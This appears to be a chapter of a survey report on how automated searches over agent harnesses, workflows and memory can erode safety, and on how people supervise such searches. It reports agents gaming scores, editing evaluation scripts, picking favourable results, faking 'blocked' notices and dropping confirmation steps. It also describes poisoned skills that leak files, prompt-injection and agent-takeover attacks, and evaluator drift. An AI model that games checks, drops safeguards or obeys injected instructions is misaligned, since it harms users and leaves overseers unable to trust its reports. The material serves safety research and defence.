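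Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had earlier reported different figures. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a second-hand account from July, gives rates of 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the final one and 42% for the human-tuned one. Neither account explains the change. The older percentages match 24, 13 and 16 out of 38, so the company may have used the same combinations and later changed its verdict on a few. The paper is the better source because it states how each case was scored, but the overall pattern is the same in both.

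Srikanth and colleagues do not know which rewrites caused the drop. One candidate is an instruction that AIDE₈₅ adds to every request for code. It reminds the model that private data will decide the score and tells it to prefer approaches that generalize. Instructions had a weak effect in *BaitBench*, but this one may work better because it gives the model a practical reason to avoid overfitting.

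AIDE²'s use of hidden data to grade its agents may matter more. An agent whose solutions look good only on public scores gets a low private grade, so the search rejects it without a separate check for cheating. A search that relied on public scores might have kept some of the rewrites that AIDE² rejected. Srikanth and colleagues did not run the same search with public grading, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the hidden data.

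## Whether a discovered policy stays safe

A hidden test that catches cheating can still miss a program that does its task well but causes harm along the way, unless the test also checks for that harm. Most of the searches described so far score accuracy, speed or cost. Zheng and colleagues' objective for AutoTTS, for example, has no term for safety. Leaving safety out is reasonable for maths contests but riskier for a harness, which may determine whether an agent asks before it deletes a file.

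### How selection removes safeguards

Safeguards usually use extra resources or lower the measured score. A confirmation step uses tokens, and in a simulated test there may be nobody to answer it. A refusal counts as a failure if the score only measures finished tasks. A second agent that checks the first one's work adds model calls. If the score leaves out the harm that these steps prevent, a candidate without them scores slightly higher and the search keeps it. The explorer may drop a safeguard by accident during a rewrite with some other aim.

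A search may remove a safeguard even when keeping it wouldn't lower the score. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) describes self-improving harnesses that added guards against failures that had never happened. The guards had no measured effect on task results, so selection by score did not favor removing them. By the same logic, selection by score does not favor keeping a useful guard if it never comes into play on the search set.

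Agents that complete more tasks aren't necessarily safer. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tested existing harnesses, not ones found by a search. In the OpenClaw harness, Claude Opus 4.6 completed more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro but did notably worse on safety. A search that chose between the two by task completion would have picked the less safe one.

Still, the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of selection a possible cause of drift and adds that usefulness and safety are not necessarily opposed. Some checks improve both. An agent that runs its tests before handing in code makes fewer dangerous mistakes and scores better, so a search will tend to keep that habit. The safeguards it may drop are those whose benefits the score doesn't measure.

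### A safety floor

Suppose a search over harnesses for an office agent has produced two candidates. With the cautious one, the agent asks for confirmation before it deletes a file or sends a message outside the company, and with the quick one it acts at once. The score $J$ is the share of tasks finished, minus 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens used per task. The safety score $S$ is the share of a separate set of risky requests that the agent handles without causing harm. All the numbers are invented.

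| Candidate | Tasks finished | Tokens per task | $J$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.78 | 9,000 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Quick | 0.82 | 7,000 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A search that maximises $J$ returns the quick candidate. With a safety floor, the search instead solves

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(\pi) \ge s_{\min}$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable safety score. If $s_{\min}$ is 0.95, the quick candidate is out, however well it does on ordinary tasks, and the search returns the cautious one.

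Another option is to add safety to the score with a weight $\eta$ and maximise $J + \eta S$. The cautious candidate then wins only if $\eta$ is above $0.06/0.26 \approx 0.23$. Even with a larger weight, good task performance can make up for poor safety. At $\eta = 0.5$ the cautious candidate scores 1.17 and the quick one 1.10. But if the quick candidate finished 92% of its tasks with the same number of tokens, its $J$ would be 0.85 and it would win with a score of 1.20.

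The floor can also fail, because $S$ is an estimate. A program that truly handles 92% of risky requests safely has about an 18% chance of passing a 95% floor on 100 random requests. If a search tries 20 such programs and tests each on its own requests, at least one will almost certainly pass. A floor therefore needs a large test set and some margin, and the winning program needs to be retested on new requests. The floor also protects only against the kinds of harm the requests cover.

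*SafeEvolve* (2026) edits one part of a harness at a time and rejects any edit that makes safety, ordinary task performance or the quality of execution worse than in the current version. These checks use the search's own runs, so an edit can still pass by luck.

Some evidence suggests that searches respond when the score includes more than task success. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) reports harness searches in which some tasks were impossible and the agent was supposed to recognise this and stop. When the score counted only correct stops, the rate of correct stops on command-line tasks rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. A separate search that also counted solved tasks raised correct stops from 53.1% to 76.6% and solved tasks from 55.8% to 72.1%. These figures come from the tasks used to choose the harnesses, and the two searches used different tasks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of changing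 the score.

The same work shows how a harness can raise a safety score without making the agent more careful. In one test on 64 tasks, the output included 53 valid notices that a task was blocked, but the harness had written all of them. The success rate was 82.8% counting all notices and zero counting only the agent's own.

A simpler approach is to put safeguards where the search can't edit them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent that edits its own harness may remove the safety restrictions in it. Its system therefore keeps these restrictions in parts the agent can't modify, such as isolated environments and a fixed interface for running code. This works well for harms that outside software can detect. For example, a sandbox can block network access but can't determine whether a customer deserves a refund.

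### A workflow search that made refusals rarer

The most direct evidence that a search can reduce safety comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They studied self-evolving agents, which improve by changing their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. To evolve workflows, they used AFlow, a program search that arranges model calls in code and scores each arrangement on tasks. They ran it for 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems, using an open Qwen model.

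They then gave the starting workflow and the winner a set of requests for harmful code. Refusals fell from 36.3% with the starting workflow to 5.6% with the winner, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow looked innocuous. It wrote three solutions independently and had a model pick the best, but the model tended to pick more detailed answers. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation of doing so.

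Picking from three drafts could explain much of this drop by itself. If each draft independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the picker always preferred an answer, the workflow would refuse only when all three drafts were refusals, or $0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$ of the time. In practice, drafts for the same request tend to be alike, so the real effect is probably smaller. Still, picking from several drafts is an ordinary way to improve code, and it can also make refusals much rarer.

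The search contributed to the decline because it chose this workflow using a score that left out refusals. However, an engineer who added the same picking step by hand would probably have had the same problem. Shao and colleagues tested one winning workflow with one model and did not run a second search that included safety in the score. Adding a safety instruction to the picking step raised refusals only slightly, to 13.1%.

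### Memory, tools and weights

In most other studies of self-evolving agents, the agent accumulates experience without a search that compares candidates. These studies are less direct evidence about discovered policies but are relevant to harnesses that store memories or write their own tools.

The evidence on memory is the strongest. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent save strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs in its memory. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat the memories as references and not rules raised the rate only to 66.9%.

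In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with seven models and three safety benchmarks. The agents learned only from harmless tasks, yet unsafe behaviour increased in all 21 comparisons. GPT-4o, for instance, carried out 50% of harmful requests in a web browser, up from 37%.

The extra memories also made the prompts longer, which can itself affect a model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the memories with additional instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the memories and 38% with the instructions, so the content of the memories was responsible for the difference. Most of the memories described how to complete a task but not when to stop. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they also refused more harmless requests.

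A decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent remembered its actions and ratings. It behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed, which a test at round 50 would have missed.

Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it for a similar task with a security risk. On average, 65.5% of the runs were unsafe. The main results don't include agents that had to start afresh on the risky task, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from reuse.

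In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for skills, written procedures an agent saves for later. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends private configuration files to a team server and has the agent save it as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent creates a script that sends the files to an outside address, whereas the same request is safe without the saved skill.

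One study tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All saved unsafe skills, and 15 still caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests. Half of the 18 learning tasks in each sequence were malicious, so the results show that harm can persist but not that it arises from ordinary work. Performance on harmless tasks improved in 15 combinations, while harm on malicious tasks rose in 17, so a ranking by performance alone would have hidden the problem. For one agent, checking skills when it saved and retrieved them reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

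In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) let a personal assistant change its standing instructions, memory or tools, using only harmless learning tasks. They then compared it with a copy that could not change. One harm they looked for was "guardrail erosion", in which the agent becomes willing to act with less authorisation or confirmation. They found failures with all three kinds of change and all three models they tested.

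Das and colleagues' method searches for failures, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. It rewrites each safety test up to five times, looking for a version that the changed agent fails and the unchanged one passes. Some of these differences will be due to chance. If both agents failed a test 25% of the time, running each once would produce this result about 19% of the time. Das and colleagues reduce this problem by having a model judge whether an earlier change caused the failure, but the result then depends on that model's judgment.

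Changes to weights matter for searches over training methods, but not for AutoTTS or harness searches with a frozen model. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested became less safe after training on tasks it had generated itself, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual over a run of 200 training steps. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

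### MaMa: a designer against an attacker

*MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, February 2026) builds safety into the search by adding an adversary. A designer proposes a system of several agents, and the adversary looks for the most damaging way to take over some of them. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it.

A system $a$ consists of its agents, their tools and the connections between them. The designer's goal is

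$$\max_a\ \big[\,q(a) + \eta\, s(a')\,\big], \qquad a' \in \arg\min_{b\,:\,d(a,b) \le \epsilon} s(b)$$

where $q(a)$ is the average quality of the system's work when nobody attacks it, and $s(a')$ is its average safety under the worst attack. The distance $d(a,b)$ is the number of agents whose instructions the adversary has replaced, and it can replace at most $\epsilon$. It can't change the tools or connections. The main experiments use $\epsilon = 1$ and $\eta = 1$.

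The search runs for 25 rounds:

1. The designer receives an earlier system, its quality score and the five strongest attacks on it.
2. It makes one change, such as adding an agent or rewriting one agent's instructions.
3. The adversary tries 25 attacks on the new system, learning from the most successful ones as it goes.
4. The system joins the archive with its quality score and its five strongest attacks.

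The search returns the system with the highest sum of quality and safety under attack. GPT-5.1 designs the systems, and their agents run on Llama 3.3. The adversary is a smaller Qwen model, because some models refuse to write attacks. Two other models rate quality and safety from 1 to 5, and their ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 50 runs.

The search begins with a system that already has common defences, such as giving each agent only the tools it needs. These did little against the adversary, which got a personal assistant to transfer large sums of money and a coding team to delete all the user's files. The table gives average safety scores for the starting system, without and with attacks, and then for the system that MaMa found.

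| Environment | Start, no attack | Start, attacked | MaMa, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

Each figure is the average of the five least safe runs out of 25. Nöther and colleagues also ran the search without the adversary, which makes it similar to AFlow. MaMa's systems were safer under attack than the ones from that search, and their work was about as good and sometimes better. The comparison shows that including an adversary in the search helps, but it doesn't show that a search for quality alone makes the starting system less safe.

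The best designs typically require one agent to request any important action, another to draft it and a third to approve it. Penalizing token use in the score would discourage these extra steps. MaMa has no such penalty, only a limit of 50 messages and tool calls per run, so its quality scores don't account for the extra tokens the safeguards use. The search took two to five days per environment on two large graphics chips.

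### Attacks that MaMa's adversary did not find

The formula is based on the worst possible attack, but the adversary can only return the worst it finds in 25 attempts. The real worst case may be worse, and how much worse depends on the adversary's skill. When Nöther and colleagues compared adversaries on travel planning, the five strongest attacks from Gemma 3 lowered safety to 2.2, while those from a small Mistral model lowered it only to 4.84, which would have made the system seem almost perfectly safe to a team that used the Mistral model.

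They therefore tested the finished systems against attacks that the search had not included. In a targeted attack, the adversary had to make a specific agent take a specific harmful action. In a tool injection, the adversary hid malicious instructions in a tool's output. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Guardian Agents is an existing defence that adds agents to intercept messages and stop the run if they detect something malicious.

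| Environment | Targeted: start | Targeted: Guardian Agents | Targeted: MaMa | Injection: best other defence | Injection: MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56.5% | 52.4% | 17.0% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Personal assistant | 39.5% | 30.6% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 24.5% |
| Financial articles | 9.0% | 5.6% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Code generation | 46.7% | 44.8% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 9.7% |

MaMa's defences work against attacks it did not train on, but they are far from complete. About a quarter of targeted attacks on the coding system still succeeded, as did about a quarter of injections against the personal assistant. On injections against the coding system, MaMa did no better than telling the agents to treat marked text as data. The zero success rates for injections on financial articles are weak evidence for the defences, because those agents use their tools only at the end of a run, when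 an injection comes too late to work.

Safety also held up when a different model played the adversary, and in most systems when the adversary controlled up to three agents. With more than three, it often dropped steeply. When the search assumed three compromised agents instead of one, the personal assistant's quality fell from 3.4 to 1.5. Nöther and colleagues say that assuming more compromised agents produces safer systems, but their safety scores rose in only two of the four environments and fell in the other two.

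A more varied adversary might find more of the missing attacks. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar contests in language model training. Some methods make an attack stop working once the attacker has found it, so the attacker has to look for new kinds. Others train the defender against many different attackers.

MaMa's score is also a weighted sum of quality and safety, with no minimum safety score. At $\eta = 1$, a system with quality 5 and safety 3 ties with one that scores 4 on both. Users could avoid this trade by applying a minimum safety score to the archive after the search, which would require no new runs.

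### Can people audit a discovered policy?

Researchers disagree about how much of this risk applies to automatic design in general. Zheng and colleagues write that they "do not foresee direct negative societal impacts" from AutoTTS, except that more efficient reasoning could help people with harmful aims. El and colleagues, who studied the ADAS method for writing whole agents, warn that such systems are "difficult to audit or control prior to deployment". Neither group tested its claim. Both could be right, because they describe very different programs. An AutoTTS controller has five possible actions and is a few hundred lines long, while an ADAS agent can arrange model calls in any way that code allows.

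A narrow set of actions rules out many harms. An AutoTTS controller can't send a message or delete a file, as long as the surrounding software enforces the limits. But it can affect whether a model refuses a request, because it chooses among the model's answers. For example, a controller might take a majority vote over 64 attempts, counting all refusals as one answer and all other responses as another. If the model refused a request in 36% of its attempts, the vote would almost never be a refusal, while at 64% it almost always would be. Zheng and colleagues tested their controller only on maths and science questions, so its effect on refusals is unknown.

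People can read discovered code, which is an advantage, but the AFlow result shows that reading can miss problems. The winning workflow looked harmless, and the problem appeared only when Shao and colleagues ran it on harmful requests. Code shows which model calls a program makes, but not what the model will write in response. Reading is better suited to finding a forbidden tool or a missing confirmation step.

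Written explanations can also mislead an auditor. Some of the comments in AutoTTS's winning controller contradict its code, and in *Phantom Guardrails* the harnesses' new guards came from diagnoses of failures that never occurred. Such errors probably become harder to find as programs grow, but El and colleagues don't measure how quickly auditing gets harder.

The last concern is scale. If a service handles a million requests a day and its policy skips a necessary confirmation once in 10,000 requests, it takes 100 unsafe actions a day. Ten separately written policies with the same average error rate would cause as many, but probably on different kinds of request. With a single policy, everyone who makes the same kind of request may run into the same fault, and trying again may not help, though one correction fixes it everywhere. This argument rests on arithmetic, and none of these studies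 followed a discovered policy into wide use. Before adopting a discovered policy, it would be sensible to repeat the test that exposed the AFlow workflow, which only requires running the old and new policies on the same risky requests and comparing how often each one refuses or asks first.

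## What people still decide, and how laboratories supervise

Before a search starts, someone has to choose its goal, the moves the explorer may make, the data, the feedback the explorer gets, the budget and when to stop. The last decision is whether to adopt the discovered policy. The table shows who decides what in four of the searches described earlier.

| Decision | AutoTTS | Weak-to-strong study | AIDE² | Hyperagents |
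|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People, but the explorer judges which accuracies count as similar | People | People | People |
| Permitted moves | People: five actions and one adjustable setting | People set the rules, agents choose the methods | People: any rewrite of the research agent | People: any edit to the task agent or meta-agent |
| Data | People | People | People | People |
| Feedback | People build the evaluator, the explorer writes the logging code | People build the score, agents choose when to ask for it | People, who keep the private data hidden | People fix the score, the program keeps its own notes |
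| Budget | People set five rounds, the explorer adds sandbox tests | People set the total, agents divide it up | People set a sum per task, research agents spend it | People |
| Stopping | After five rounds | People | People for the outer loop, an empty budget for each research agent | People |
| Adoption | People | People | People | People |

People still make almost all the decisions about the goal, the data and adoption. The explorers have taken over the most decisions in the middle rows, where even a small task like writing the logging code affects what evidence the next round will have.

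### What "no human in the loop" means

The phrase usually means only that nobody intervenes between the rounds of one run. People often change the setup before the next run, as they did in the weak-to-strong study when they found agents cheating.

In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Google engineers Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) asked an agent to speed up Google's open-source framework for building agents. The first run took two hours and had only a one-paragraph goal. The agent found real speedups, but it also subtly changed a public data format, although the prompt said to leave the public interface unchanged. It ran only 216 of the project's nearly 17,000 tests.

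The engineers then gave the agent their team's written guidelines and turned on a mode that keeps the goal in view during a long run. The second run lasted 11 hours without supervision, and this time the agent ran all the tests. It went better largely because of what people had learned from the first run.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: an evaluator that changes

The main scoring method stays fixed in all four searches in the table. That is a problem for work that no program can score directly, such as a research paper. A fixed test also stops being useful once the agents pass nearly all of it.

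Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator improve during the search. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. Their system, developed at Cambridge and several other institutions, builds on Hyperagents. Each program in its archive contains agents that do the work, evaluators that judge it, and a meta-agent that can edit both. The search goes as follows:

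1. For a stretch of the search called an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the task agents, so their scores are comparable.
2. Meanwhile, the meta-agent also writes new evaluators. The system tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers with real accept or reject decisions.
3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator that did best on those examples takes over. If there is a tie, the old one stays.
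4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and regrades earlier agents only when the search returns to them.

An evaluator could win in step 3 by luck, so the system compares cautious estimates of accuracy. For an evaluator with $S$ right answers and $F$ wrong ones, the estimate is

$$\text{BB} = \text{Quantile}_{0.05}\big[\text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)\big]$$

An evaluator's score is the accuracy it exceeds with 95% probability, assuming that all accuracies were equally likely before testing. An evaluator that gets 8 of 10 examples right scores 0.53, while one that gets 70 of 100 right scores 0.62. The second ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy because it was tested on more examples.

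The fixed examples tie the changing score to human judgement. If every evaluator's estimated accuracy on them is within $\eta$ of its true accuracy, a new evaluator can be at most $2\eta$ less accurate than the one it replaces. If the estimates are off by up to 2 points, for example, a replacement could lose at most 4 points of accuracy.

This guarantee applies only to work that resembles the examples. The agents write papers to get them accepted by the current reviewer, and a reviewer that is accurate on human papers may often accept bad papers written this way. Iacob and colleagues found that a reviewer from a comparable search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To counter this, they collected the AI papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The search then produced a reviewer that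 accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and was still right on 80% of the labelled examples.

But nobody had judged whether those AI papers deserved to be accepted. Similar acceptance rates are correct only if the AI papers are about as good as the human ones, and this part of the score relies on that assumption. If the AI papers improved a lot, a reviewer trained this way might reject good work.

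The results are strongest where an independent test exists. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the search used the benchmark's own tests and added an evolving code reviewer as a second signal. Its best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, versus 75.0% for the search with fixed evaluators.

The evidence on papers is weaker. At about the same search cost, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the new system's papers and 21.8% of the other search's. All four favored the new system, including the three from elsewhere, but no human reviewed the papers. On olympiad proofs, the best new agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and an existing human-designed system averaged 4.07, a difference well within the margin of error. The human-designed system got full marks on more of the proofs, 55.0% compared with 48.3%.

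*The Red Queen hypothesis*, a July 2026 announcement from the University of Cambridge, describes the work as preliminary and calls for longer searches to find out how far it can scale.

### Consensus objective aggregation: a vote among objectives

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, go further and have language models write the objectives. Their search looks for programs that solve 3-SAT problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values for many variables that satisfy a long list of three-part conditions. A program that is fast with 100 variables may be useless with 1,000, and testing every candidate on large problems would take too much computation. A good objective therefore has to predict which programs will scale, using tests that need little computation.

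No single objective does this reliably, so the system collects many and lets them vote. Each objective ranks all the candidates. To compare two objectives, the system uses Kendall's $\tau$, the share of candidate pairs that both put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Objective $i$ then gets a weight

$$w_i \propto \max(\tilde{\tau}_i,\, 0)\cdot 0.9^{\,t-t_i}$$

where $\tilde{\tau}_i$ is its median $\tau$ with the other objectives and $t - t_i$ is its age in rounds. Objectives that disagree with most of the others get no weight, and older ones gradually lose influence. The weights add up to 1. The consensus score of candidate $j$ is

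$$C_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{R_{ij}}{n-1}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is its rank under objective $i$, counting from 0, and $n$ is the number of candidates. Lower scores are better.

Here is an invented example with three candidates and four objectives of the same age:

| Objective | Ranking, best first | Median $\tau$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | A, C, B | 0.33 | 0.33 |
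| 4 | C, B, A | −1 | 0 |

The consensus scores are 0 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.83 for C, so A wins with the lowest score and C comes last. Disregarding objective 4 was right if it was a bad objective. But if it was the only one that tested programs on large problems, C was the program people wanted.

Zhang and colleagues recognise this risk and call such a majority an echo chamber. In their search, 23 similar objectives out of 42 held 74% of the weight. A supervising agent can change the weights using its knowledge of the research goal, but its changes raised this group's share to 90%. GPT-5.2 both wrote the objectives and supervised them, so the objectives may well leave out whatever that model tends to overlook.

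The search found good programs. On new problems with 2,560 variables, its leading program needed a median of about 655,000 steps, while the tuned starting program had solved fewer than half of the problems after 25 million steps. The median number of steps therefore fell by a factor of more than 38, though running time may not have improved as much. On one hard set of 3-SAT problems generated in a different way, however, the new program needed more steps than the tuned starting program at the largest size both could solve.

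It is less clear that the voting helped. A search with one fixed objective, which the researchers supplied, found the fastest program. When they repeated that search, it solved problems with only up to 640 variables, down from 2,560. The consensus search reached 1,810 variables in the original campaign and 1,280 in a later run. Voting may make a search more consistent, but two runs of each are too few to show it.

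The vote avoided one clear mistake. The fixed objective ranked a program second out of 414 because it did well on small problems, although nobody had tested it on large ones. The vote ranked the same program 172nd.

This score stays tied to human aims through the goal that people wrote, the objective they supplied at the start and the fixed procedure for running programs on test problems. The voting formula only measures agreement. It lacks labelled examples like those in the Red Queen system, which can show that a popular evaluator is wrong. People also limited what each agent could change. In early experiments with fewer limits, agents drifted from the goal, edited the evaluation scripts and picked out favourable results.

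### Google DeepMind: agents with their own compute

AI companies now use agents to help develop their next models, but they publish much less about this than academic groups publish about their own searches. Some of what the companies publish is measurements, and some is just statements by executives.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, said on the company's podcast in November 2026 that agents control part of its computing power. According to Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, the agents plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini model, and Kavukcuoglu thinks recursive self-improvement is still some way off. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, writes that the agents also choose which experiments to run and manage the budgets, while people can see their reasoning. The company has not disclosed how much computing power the agents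 control or which experiments they run.

People set the total budget in all four searches in the table, and presumably still do at Google DeepMind. Outsiders can't tell how much this arrangement matters there because they don't know the size of the agents' share.

Kavukcuoglu seemed more enthusiastic in another interview a few days later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's progress and promised to keep human oversight. The two interviews are compatible if he meant a process that runs by itself in the earlier one and AI that helps people build its successor in the later one.

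Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. According to The News International's account of the report, the share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters or more of the work rose from 44% to 91% between April and September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

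These figures are compatible. Agents can write most of the code while people still decide what it should do, and writing code faster doesn't help much if a project is waiting for a training run. But the report came out before the podcast and assesses a model that was already finished, so it may not reflect what agents are doing for the next model.

Google DeepMind (2025) updated its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to extend safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced machine-learning research abilities. The company carries out these reviews itself, arguing in detail that it has reduced a risk to a manageable level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, criticises the framework's governance section as thin and its external accountability as limited.

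### OpenAI and Anthropic

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

This measurement covers only tasks that OpenAI's staff chose to hand over, so it doesn't show what share of all research the agents could do. The rate could also rise because researchers got better at picking suitable tasks. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the tasks come from OpenAI's internal work. OpenAI claimed in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", but whether that is true depends on what one expects of an intern.

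Anthropic is the only one of the three for which an outside evaluator, METR, has estimated the overall acceleration. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. METR also thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

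Readers can't fully check this estimate either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing therefore doesn't confirm METR's estimate, although it is consistent with it.

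These reports do not show that Anthropic is speeding up and Google is not. METR estimated how quickly models improve on one kind of task, while Google did its own assessment of its whole research process.

None of the figures measures how well people supervise the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far companies have automated AI research and whether oversight keeps pace. A company could, for instance, plant known errors in agents' work and report how many its reviewers catch, which would be more informative than a promise to keep humans involved.

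### Approving the objective

A person can review the objective before a search starts, which takes little work compared with reviewing what the search produces. Working out a good objective is the slow part, and it took some users of AlphaEvolve months.

There is good evidence that what the objective includes matters. In the jailbreak search, for example, an extra check kept the search from favouring models that refuse too much. But someone has to think of a side effect before they can add a check for it. The people who ran the AFlow search could have approved its objective without noticing that it left out refusals.

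If the objective changes during the search, one approval at the start is not enough. Reviewing the changes is still manageable in both of the systems above. The Red Queen system replaces its evaluator at increasingly long intervals. If the interval doubled each time, starting at 10 evaluations, a search of 1,280 evaluations would have seven points at which a person might need to approve a new evaluator. In the 3-SAT search, a person would have had to read 42 objectives, about a tenth as many as the candidate programs. Neither team tested having a person review these changes.

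### Sampling candidates

Another option is to read a random sample of candidates while the search is running. If a share $p$ of them break the rules, a reviewer who reads $k$ will see at least one violation with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

In the search for methods against ten alignment failures, a monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. At that rate, a person would need to read about 120 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a violation. Reading them at half an hour each would take 60 hours. At the $150 an hour that the same study assumed for a researcher, this would cost about $9,000, half the model cost of the entire weak-to-strong run.

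Random sampling therefore works well for finding common cheats but is slow to find rare ones. Reading only the 39 flagged attempts would take about 20 hours, but it would miss any cheats the monitor missed. A sensible compromise is to read the flagged attempts and a few random ones, which would give some idea of the monitor's mistakes.

There is little direct evidence for this checkpoint. People at Sakana AI noticed that their agent had removed the markers for fake tool use while examining a suspiciously perfect score rather than a random sample. The weak-to-strong agents also found new cheats after people patched the old ones, so catching a violation early doesn't end the problem.

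### Reviewing the winner

Most searches produce one program that people might use, so reviewing it carefully takes much less work than reading hundreds of candidates. Reviewing the AutoTTS controller takes an afternoon. The overnight run at Google produced six proposed optimisations across 32 files, which would take longer to review, but a team that knows the code could still do it.

That run also shows that human reviewers can reject work that has passed every automated check. The agent had run all 16,892 tests and corrected a bug in its own code just before it finished, but the engineers accepted only two of its six proposals. Those two cut one kind of overhead by about 40% in long sessions and made the package load 21% faster. This is one example from a product launch, and reviewers can reject a change for reasons other than safety.

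Replacing the human reviewer with a model would save time, but in the DeepSWE experiment, Iacob and colleagues found that only their best AI reviewer rejected most of the faulty code. People who only read the code can miss problems too, as the AFlow workflow showed, so reviewers should also run the winning design on risky requests.

### Staged adoption and rollback

In staged adoption, a new policy first handles a small share of real requests, and people increase that share only if nothing goes wrong. If something does, they return to the old policy (rollback). Staged adoption delays the benefits and requires keeping both policies running.

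The service from the previous section handles a million requests a day, and its policy skips a necessary confirmation once in 10,000 requests. If the policy gets 1% of the requests, it makes about one such mistake a day. Over three days, the expected total is three, and there is a 95% chance of at least one. Sending it every request from the start would cause about 300 in the same time.

This helps only if someone recognises the mistake when it happens. A skipped confirmation may go unnoticed if the user would have agreed anyway, and a policy that behaves well for three days may behave badly later. The customer-service agent that learned to give unreasonable refunds still seemed fine after 50 rounds of simulated work.

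Gradual release is common in software, but none of the studies described here measured how well it works for discovered policies. The nearest example is Google's scheduling rule, which engineers tested on recent workloads before they put it on every machine. A rule like that is easy to roll back because engineers can reinstate the old one. Rollback is harder for an agent that has deleted files or sent messages. It is also harder for an agent that saves memories or skills, because restoring the old code would leave them in place. The team would also have to restore the agent's memory from before the change.
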